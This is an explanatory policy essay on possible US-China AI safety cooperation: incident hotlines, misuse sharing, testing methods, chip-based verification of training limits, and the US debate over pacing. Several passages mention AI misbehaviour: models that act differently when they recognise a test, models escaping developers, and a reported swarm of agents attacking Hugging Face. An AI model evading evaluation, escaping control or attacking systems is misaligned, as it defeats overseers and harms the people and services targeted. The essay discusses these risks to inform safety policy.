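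Washington and Moscow set up a text hotline in 1963. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to investigate an Israeli attack on an American ship, the *Liberty*. His message gave Moscow an innocent explanation for the flights before it could draw a worse conclusion. In 1971 the two governments also promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. This promise is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel.

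China does sometimes give notice. The Pentagon said it received some warning before China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But China planned that launch and had time to decide what to say. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline had such a habit, sending test messages every hour. The US and Chinese governments could exchange reports of minor incidents, which would also show whether anyone was reading them.

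### Signs of misuse by non-state actors

In his interview with Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan suggests that the two governments share limited information about attempts to misuse AI (Hass and Chan). This could include examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and the types of groups involved. For example, an American company might notice a gang splitting its request for help with an attack on a hospital into dozens of harmless-looking questions. If the governments shared that pattern, Chinese companies could search their own records for it without anyone having to name a customer.

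AI companies would do most of the work because they hold these records. The two governments could exchange the results through their police forces, which already cooperate on some crimes. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against telecommunications and online fraud had produced results. Xiao lists fraud committed with AI among the subjects for cooperation.

Sharing becomes risky when the attackers work for one of the governments. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. If American officials told Beijing how the company had caught the group, the hackers could learn to hide better. The two governments also disagree about who is a criminal, and Beijing could ask for help against exiled dissidents.

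A government that withheld information would rarely get caught, because it could say it had found nothing, so it makes sense to start small. At a Brookings event in October, Chan called for "selective sharing" that could begin with discussions of publicly known incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Xiao also proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, and protected categories of infrastructure. A pledge not to attack hospitals would need no inspectors because hospitals would notice an attack, though investigators would still have to work out who was responsible. Power grids would be harder to protect this way, since each country's military may want to be able to attack the other's grid in a war.

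### Methods of testing models

In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether Beijing has agreed.

Singer would start the dialogue with testing. He compares it to crash-testing cars, but warns that AI tests are still immature and that models keep changing after release. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems before release.

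Singer thinks neither country should explain how its testers prompt models to disclose sensitive data, since an attacker could use the same prompts. Nor should either share specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, which could help someone make a weapon. American officials could therefore describe how they choose expert testers and what counts as a failure, but keep the biological questions secret. Singer also wants them to consult AI companies about what is safe to say, while bearing in mind that the companies have their own interests.

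Sheehan considers these discussions "delicate but doable". If a technical subject proves too risky, he would have the experts discuss general approaches instead. According to China Daily, he suggested at the Brookings event that they discuss how to build closed test environments that can contain a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both look like good choices, since better containment does little to make a model more powerful and companies in both countries need it.

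American and Chinese experts could check each other's testing methods by trying them on the same open-weight model. If the American testers found a danger that the Chinese testers had missed, they could compare procedures without either side revealing a secret model. These trials would also soon show whether a government was offering only useless methods.

An exchange of methods could turn into an argument about access to models. American testers can download most leading Chinese models, while the strongest American ones are closed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system, and officials in Washington can easily mistake that argument for an attempt to obtain American technology.

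Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss tests, incident reports and responsible release. She also wants virtual meetings, or meetings in third countries, where researchers could talk without worrying that it would affect their future travel or cause trouble for their employers.

### AI safety in parallel

Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each government acts at home, and officials meet to compare threats, tests and rules. He thinks the most important decisions will be "made within the two countries, not between them", and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. Castro (2025) similarly argues in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* that the two countries can cooperate on technical safety without shared laws or matching regulations.

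This is harder than exchanging test methods, which a few experts could do, because it makes AI safer only if governments impose burdens on their own companies. China's regulators have more experience doing that, and Sheehan says their rules have not dramatically slowed innovation. He thinks American officials could learn from how the system works, though he does not want the United States to copy rules that restrict speech.

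In the meetings, American experts could learn how well their Chinese counterparts understand a danger. To judge whether Chinese companies will delay a profitable model because of it, the American side would have to look instead at what China requires of companies and what the companies publish.

Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough if the technology develops badly. Better information would not get the two countries out of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and each government might even use the other's inaction to excuse its own. The approach works best against dangers that a country would want to reduce even if its rival did nothing, such as a model being stolen or escaping from its developer.

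Sheehan also opposes using the AI Dialogue to bargain over chips. Safety work needs sustained effort, and he doubts officials would do it well if they saw it as a concession to another country.

### Human control of nuclear and other military decisions

Neither government can check the other's pledges on military AI, since the software is hidden inside command systems. That matters little for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because neither government wants to break it.

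Sun wants to make the principle more precise and widen it. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, then extend it to other strategic weapons. Britain and France already made a similar statement with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the most significant addition.

Sun suggests making the principle more precise by dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps and identifying the risks of AI at each. For example, sensors detect a possible launch, analysts judge whether it is a missile, officers prepare options, and a leader decides. The last step is the only one the Lima statement clearly covers.

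Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants red lines that both sides can accept. One possibility is to require a person to use data that no AI has processed to confirm any report of a launch. Because official talks on such sensitive systems are difficult, Sun wants think tanks, scholars and retired officers to work on the details first in Track 2 meetings.

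Agreement on conventional weapons is harder because AI can give an army an advantage it would not want to give up. Chan expected in May that neither country would accept binding limits on its military abilities (Hass and Chan). Bessent's announcement in November does not contradict this, because the two governments have published no binding text. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control, and did not mention military decisions. The two governments could begin by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese.

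### Limits on training, and how to check them

Limits on training would demand the most of both countries. They might agree, for example, not to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power until it had passed certain safety tests. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on officials at the September talks to discuss pacing, the deliberate slowing or spacing out of stronger models.

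James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no." According to China Daily, he said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations would need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

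The R Street Institute objected that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is true of models, but inspectors could count the chips used to train them. Companies train frontier models on many thousands of advanced chips, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and are visible in satellite images.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to check how chips had been used to train AI models. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips, then repeat parts of the recorded training to check that it produced the same fingerprints. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile large numbers of them.

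Inspectors could need to sample only a few hundred chips. If a forbidden training run uses 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip used in the run. The chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. But inspectors can't sample chips in a building they don't know about.

Other methods could help with hidden chips. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues, including Brundage, described six verification approaches that inspectors could combine. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warned that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

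Even imperfect detection can discourage cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country that dropped its safeguards while its rival kept them gained 0.5. If the rival would respond to a discovery by dropping its own safeguards for one round, the cheat would lose 1.5, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. This weakens McGuire's argument that limits are impossible to verify. But if a government thinks one secret training run could win the AI race permanently, it has far more to gain by cheating, and even a high chance of discovery may not stop it.

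Monitoring also creates new suspicions. A chip that reports what it is doing could also send out secrets. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, after American politicians had proposed tracking where exported chips went. China would hardly accept monitoring that only American engineers understood, and the United States would worry about Chinese inspectors in its laboratories. Developers also keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power, so a limit on computing power may be too loose a year after it is set.

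The two countries could jointly study how to verify limits on AI before agreeing to any. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies verification as one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to research together. If engineers from both countries tried and failed to defeat the same monitoring device, each government would have some reason to rely on it.

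### Which agencies could carry out an agreement

Even if the two presidents want an agreement, they may lack officials who can carry it out. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because usually the agencies with power cannot test frontier models and the people who know how have little influence.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and other institutes |
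| Assessing threats to security | National Security Agency and cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Talking to the other government | Treasury and State Department | Foreign and Commerce ministries |
| Approving a release | No agency with clear authority | Cyberspace Administration, mainly for content |

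The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but AI companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Its position has also been insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order on AI security.

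That order also complicates talks with China. It has security agencies set a benchmark for hacking ability, used to identify the models the government should examine before release. The benchmark is classified, so American officials could not readily offer it to China as a shared threshold for tests or warnings.

When the US government lacks specific authority to restrict an AI model, it can sometimes use existing law instead. In June the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. But China can learn little from an emergency order against one model about what the United States would do about the next one.

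China has a regulator that can stop a model's release, but the country's best testers work outside that regulator. The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself, although several of its member institutes do. Asia Society thinks the AI Dialogue could push Beijing to give a few of these institutes more authority.

China's negotiators may also lack the power to keep a promise. Asia Society says the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Commerce Ministry has more influence through export controls, but other bodies can overrule it. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent, has more political power than either ministry, but he oversees finance and trade, not the security services.

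Incident warnings require the least institutional support, since each government could start with a duty officer, a technical adviser and permission to send a message. Exchanging test methods would require regular contact between laboratories, which existing restrictions could hinder. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese safety network, on the Entity List in 2025, so an American expert who explained a test to its researchers might need an export licence.

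## How the American debate over AI safety could shape the talks

American negotiators can promise China only what their own government is willing to do, and Americans disagree about what that should be. Some want to slow the development of AI, while others believe that slowing down would give China the lead. They also want different things from Beijing. Whoever wins this debate will largely decide what American officials offer and ask for in the AI Dialogue.

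### Winning the race

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, but Trump dismissed it a day later. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was correct.

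Trump is willing to discuss guardrails with Xi, but he does not want them to slow American companies down, and above all he wants China to stay behind in AI.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, distrusts both the idea of a slowdown and the people calling for one. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out smaller rivals. When Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November 2026, Sacks called that "regulatory capture" too, Axios reported. But Sacks has been more relaxed about selling chips to China than many who want to beat it. In 2025 he defended selling Chinese companies some of Nvidia's weaker chips, partly to keep the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from taking the whole market.

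Others want to win the race by cutting off China's access to chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) praised the administration for recognising that America "must win the AI race with China" and warned about chip smuggling and loopholes in the export controls.

### The Treasury's short list

Like Trump, Bessent opposes an AI slowdown. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, in remarks published by the Center for American Progress. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Less than two weeks later, he proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents.

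Bessent wants China's help with dangers that the United States can reduce without slowing its own companies. Warnings about incidents and efforts to keep powerful models away from non-state actors both meet that condition. In May he described his task as getting "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", according to Geopolitechs.

Over the summer, after Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American ones, Bessent also floated sanctions on Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry said it would respond with "all necessary measures", The Next Web reported.

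### Pacing with China, and tighter chip controls

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

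By pacing he does not mean a halt. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which need not follow in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
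3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

In the same essay, Amodei asks Washington to stop China from buying powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He expects these steps to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

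Anthropic held this position on chips well before it called for pacing. Testifying for the company in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company again urged tighter controls in July 2026. In a paper about the state of the competition in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules.

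In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A simple calculation shows why Amodei wants both pacing and chip controls. In May, McGuire put the American lead at eight months. Suppose American companies wait 90 days with each new generation of models and lose a day of progress for each day they wait, while Chinese companies do not wait. The first wait cuts the lead to five months, the second cuts it to two, and the third puts China ahead. The lead would actually shrink more slowly, because American companies could do other work while they waited and Chinese developers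 who copy American models would have less to copy. Anything that slows Chinese companies, including chip controls, would let American companies wait longer without losing the lead.

If China also agreed to wait, the lead would stay at eight months, and China's leaders would have to explain why they had promised to remain second. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that makes its second place permanent. It proposes that Washington threaten to "throttle" China's progress to obtain a deal that binds both countries. This approach uses restrictions as leverage, while Amodei wants to keep them in place.

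The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also sees Chinese restraint as essential. Its commentary *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) calls on Washington to "get serious" about securing that restraint before slowing down.

The pace of AI and the sale of chips are thus separate questions, and Americans combine their answers in at least four ways.

| | Keep or tighten chip controls | Loosen them, or bargain with them |
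|---|---|---|
| Slow down frontier AI | Amodei | Goldstein and Salib |
| Go on at full speed | Feith | Sacks, in 2025 |

Trump has favoured both policies in the bottom row. His administration approved sales of H200 chips to China, then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

### The employees' letter, a ban and the House chairs

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September. The signatories want the government to have the means to slow this research safely, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

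Singer explains that such tools would let companies prove they were keeping their promises, but that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. The employees therefore need China to join the research before they need it to sign an agreement. Their request is probably the easiest of the American requests for Beijing to grant, since studying how to verify a limit doesn't commit anyone to accepting one.

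Members of Congress who support a ban on superintelligence need much more from China, because if only the United States observed a ban, the danger would remain and China alone would have the technology. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University, so the idea has at least some support in both countries.

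The word "superintelligence" would cause trouble in the AI Dialogue. Supporters of a ban use it to mean AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything, but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Under the administration's usage, an American official's proposal to ban it would also cover chatbots.

Lawmakers who want strict AI rules at home do not always want talks with Beijing. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted in May that China was a trustworthy partner, but in 2025 he had introduced a bill with the Republican Josh Hawley that would stop companies from releasing advanced models without taking part in government tests.

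The two House chairs who warned in November about Chinese open-weight models want less contact with Chinese AI. They want to keep those models out of federal work, and they want the United States to build up its own open models. Bessent had made the same point in September, ABC News reported. The United States can do both without Beijing's agreement. But if American and Chinese testers jointly declared a Chinese model safe, the chairs would have a harder time persuading American companies to avoid it.

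### What Americans tell pollsters

Voters appear more willing than Trump to accept slower AI progress. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked about the race directly in 2024. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national security, asked about safety rules in 2025. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about China in general.

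| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Whether to take "a careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80 percent chose rules, 9 percent chose speed |
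| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64 percent said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Chicago Council, 2025 | Whether to undertake "friendly cooperation and engagement with China", or to work to limit the growth of its power | 53 percent chose cooperation, up from 40 percent in 2024 |

The wording matters, especially in the first poll. Few people would reject a "careful" approach that keeps weapons from terrorists, and the question did not mention that China might reach powerful AI first as a result. The Gallup question is fairer because it gives a downside for each option, but it does not mention China, and the Chicago Council's question is not about AI.

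None of the four asked whether the United States should accept limits on AI if China accepted them too, or slow down if China refused. All four came before Mythos and the escapes of 2026. They suggest that a president could defend AI rules to most voters, but they do not show how many would change their minds after hearing that China was catching up.

### The race as an argument against rules

Opponents of AI regulation have invoked China for years. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, had called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI.

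The argument rests on three claims: that rules slow American companies, that China will not slow down, and that being first matters more than the safety a delay would add. An agreement with China could undermine the second claim. Bessent said the United States could not pause because the Chinese wouldn't, so if China did agree to pause, he would need another reason not to.

Some critics already reject the second claim. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called it "complete BS" in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. In September, Beijing publicly rejected a slowdown, which weakened his case.

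Only an agreement that restrained Chinese companies would answer Bessent's argument. The incident channel leaves those companies free to build as fast as they can, so an American official can support it and still oppose rules at home. Opponents of regulation therefore have a reason to welcome the AI Dialogue as long as it stays narrow, and to resist adding limits on the pace of AI development.

American climate policy shows how far an agreement abroad can change an argument at home. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound the United States without binding developing countries such as China. In November 2014 Xi stood beside Obama and announced that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Obama could now say that China was acting too, and a year later the two countries joined in the Paris Agreement. But Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican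 leader, who had argued that China would make no promise, now argued that its promise was empty, saying the deal required the Chinese "to do nothing at all for 16 years".

A Chinese promise on AI would probably get the same reply, and the quality of the evidence that China was keeping it would matter more than China's signing it. A verified delay to one Chinese model could help American supporters of rules more than a general pledge by Xi.

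The same reasoning keeps people racing in China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skill within a year. Liu writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has to join "the cruel arms race".

### Who sets the agenda and who negotiates

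Each camp would hold a different conversation with China. The table gives the likely agenda if it had its way.

| Camp | What it would raise | Whom it would probably send |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Incident warnings, non-state actors, testing before release | Finance and trade officials |
| Amodei | Ways to check compliance, then joint pacing | Model evaluators and security officials |
| The employees who signed the letter | Research on tools for pacing | Engineers |
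| Supporters of a ban | A treaty | Diplomats, with senators consulted early |
| The House chairs | Copying by Chinese companies, weak safeguards in Chinese models | Commerce and security officials |

So far the Treasury has prevailed. The September texts do not mention pacing, although the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged officials to raise it. Leicht doubts this will change soon. Before governments can negotiate over pacing, he says, companies have to agree on what counts as a paced project, find a way to check one another, and win over a president who is not interested. He also warns that if a single major developer refused to take part, the world could face nearly as much risk as before.

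Personal standing with the administration also matters. When Xi came to the White House, Altman was reportedly invited to the state dinner and Amodei was not, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Dinner guests don't negotiate, but the administration had already acted on such preferences in April, when it removed Collin Burns from the government's AI testing centre because he had worked at Anthropic. If experience at a company that favours pacing disqualifies an expert, the United States will have fewer people to send to technical talks with China.

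Congress can also restrict which agencies talk to China. In 2011 it used a spending law to bar NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from working bilaterally with China. The White House office hosted Chinese officials anyway that May, at a cost of about $3,500. In September the Justice Department argued that Congress could not forbid the president to conduct diplomacy through advisers of his choice. In October Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law. Congress renewed the restriction for years afterwards, with an exception for activities that officials certify as safe.

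Lawmakers who distrust the AI Dialogue could write a similar clause for the testing centre. Duty officers could probably still exchange warnings, since the president could assign that task to another agency. Regular work between laboratories would be much easier to stop, because it needs money and the few experts who know how to test frontier models.

### Whether an American promise would outlast an election

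Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Chinese officials know how often American presidents undo their predecessors' agreements. Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. The Senate had approved neither agreement as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote. The AI texts of September 2026 are weaker still, since each government published its own text.

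Beijing has seen one American commitment on AI lapse and another survive. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after Biden left office. But Trump did not disown Biden's pledge on nuclear weapons, and Bessent says he extended the principle to other military decisions. The pledge probably survived because it required neither government to give anything up.

Doubt about the next president can be enough to spoil a bargain. In the first numerical example, each country should guard its models only if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that the other will. Suppose Beijing is 70 percent sure that the current administration will guard American models, and sees a 50 percent chance that the next administration will continue the policy. Beijing's confidence in American safeguards after January 2029 is then 35 percent, below the 40 percent threshold.

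Beijing could still cooperate until then, provided it could stop at little loss. If a new president closed the incident channel, China would lose some warnings. But China could not recover the time if it had held back its strongest models for two years and a new president then let American companies race ahead. Uncertainty about American elections therefore favours small promises that either side can abandon without losing much.

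A law would make a larger American promise more believable. If Congress gave the government power to block risky training, as Amodei proposes, a new president could use that power less but could not repeal the law alone. Chinese officials could also read the law itself rather than rely on a politician's assurance. Analysts cited by CNA in November listed "shifting political dynamics in Washington" among the threats to the truce between Trump and Xi.

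China could also go back on its promises. Xi faces no election, but nothing in China's political system would stop him from changing course suddenly, as Beijing did on climate talks in 2022.

### Safety or containment: the exchange of September 2026

The two governments were already quarrelling over AI when Amodei's essay appeared. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

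Amodei published his essay on 12 September, twelve days before Xi was due at the White House. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The next day he told CBS News that China's possible refusal to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his plan, and called his own position on China "hawkish".

The first replies came from state media on Sunday. A Global Times editorial said the essay looked like a statement about safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times is a Communist Party tabloid. A Beijing Daily commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026), described the essay as only seeming to oppose "involution", a Chinese term for ruinous competition that the Chinese government itself campaigns against.

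Asked about the essay on Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan noted that the ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

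Trump had rejected the essay the day before Guo did, but the two governments objected to different parts of it. Trump disliked the slowdown because he thought it would help China, while Beijing attacked the restrictions, which would hurt China. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" eleven months before Guo used the same word.

#### What Beijing rejected

The essay argued that AI may escape human control, that companies should therefore slow down, and that the United States should meanwhile hold China back. Beijing's replies dealt mostly with the last claim.

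Chinese officials and state media did not deny that AI poses risks. The Global Times editorial argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". On the same weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a warning about American models and called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks, so he probably does not regard the whole subject as fearmongering.

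The Chinese experts the Global Times interviewed also criticized the restrictions. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecommunications policy, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on pacing while trying to slow its progress and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Xiao is one of the strongest Chinese advocates of working with the United States on AI safety, so her criticism is good evidence that someone in Beijing can want cooperation and still resent the essay.

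Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, came closer to questioning the danger. He said companies gain from making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because governments then treat these companies as "strategic infrastructure" and investors value them more highly. But he added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

Beijing's view of a slowdown is harder to determine. Leicht and Singer took Guo to be dismissing the calls for pacing, but he was asked about the whole essay, which raised fears about both AI and China. Beijing has its own reasons to dislike pacing. A slowdown would keep China in second place even without chip controls, and TC260 calls development the "first priority" in its framework. Singer believes the refusal "probably reflects geopolitical dynamics" and may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk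 in their own models.

Beijing rejected the chip controls but accepted that the danger exists, and it has given no sign that it would slow down if the controls disappeared. A pacing proposal that came without new restrictions would better test its willingness to do so. Joint research on the tools requested in the employees' letter would be even easier to offer.

#### Why the suspicion matters

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's question to Castillo and Chan: if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

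The suspicion became easier to hold in November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, as Amodei had asked Washington to do. Officials had long been working on such a rule for their own reasons. But to Beijing, it could look as if the administration had carried out the half of the essay that Chinese officials had called containment and ignored the half about safety.

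Harsh language about China may also make cooperation harder. In a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, "Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation" (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser also cited a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat. If so, Americans who stress the threat from China to win support for pacing may be turning voters against the agreement that pacing would need.

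Some of the people who would have to carry out technical cooperation share this distrust. Liu Shengyu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI openly and cheaply, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. A Chinese engineer who agrees may see a safety test designed with Anthropic's help as a competitor's trick. American officials could reduce this problem by sending government testers or using methods that Chinese laboratories can try themselves.

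The quarrel did not stop the talks. Both governments had announced the AI Dialogue less than two weeks after Guo's reply. Beijing apparently distinguished a company's essay from an offer by the Treasury. That distinction may be harder to make if Amodei's allies run American policy, because the officials who most wanted to discuss pacing would also be the most committed to chip controls.

### How the talks could strengthen American advocates of rules

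The public alarm in September helped put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The talks may in turn influence the debate at home. Once the president has discussed AI's dangers with Xi and agreed to exchange warnings about them, his officials will find it harder to call those dangers imaginary.

The incident channel also gives advocates of rules a practical argument. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escaped model if the company responsible has not told the government. A legal duty to report serious incidents to the government within hours would solve that problem, and an official could defend it on national security grounds without mentioning a slowdown. An exchange of testing methods would also strengthen the case for a well-funded testing centre with secure leadership.

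The talks could also provide evidence for or against the claim that China will not slow down. If Chinese officials described a model that their laboratories had delayed for safety reasons, and American experts could confirm it, opponents of AI rules would lose one of their best arguments. That argument would grow stronger if the Chinese side evaded every question about what its companies test.

The talks carry some risks for Americans who advocate AI rules. An administration that dislikes regulation can point to the AI Dialogue as proof that it is already dealing with the problem. If China broke a promise, Americans who had argued for trusting it would lose credibility, and some politicians would describe any rule that Beijing welcomed as a favour to Beijing. Advocates would reduce these risks if they first asked for rules that make sense whatever China does, such as incident reporting, and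 waited to seek limits on the pace of training until the two governments had a way to check them.
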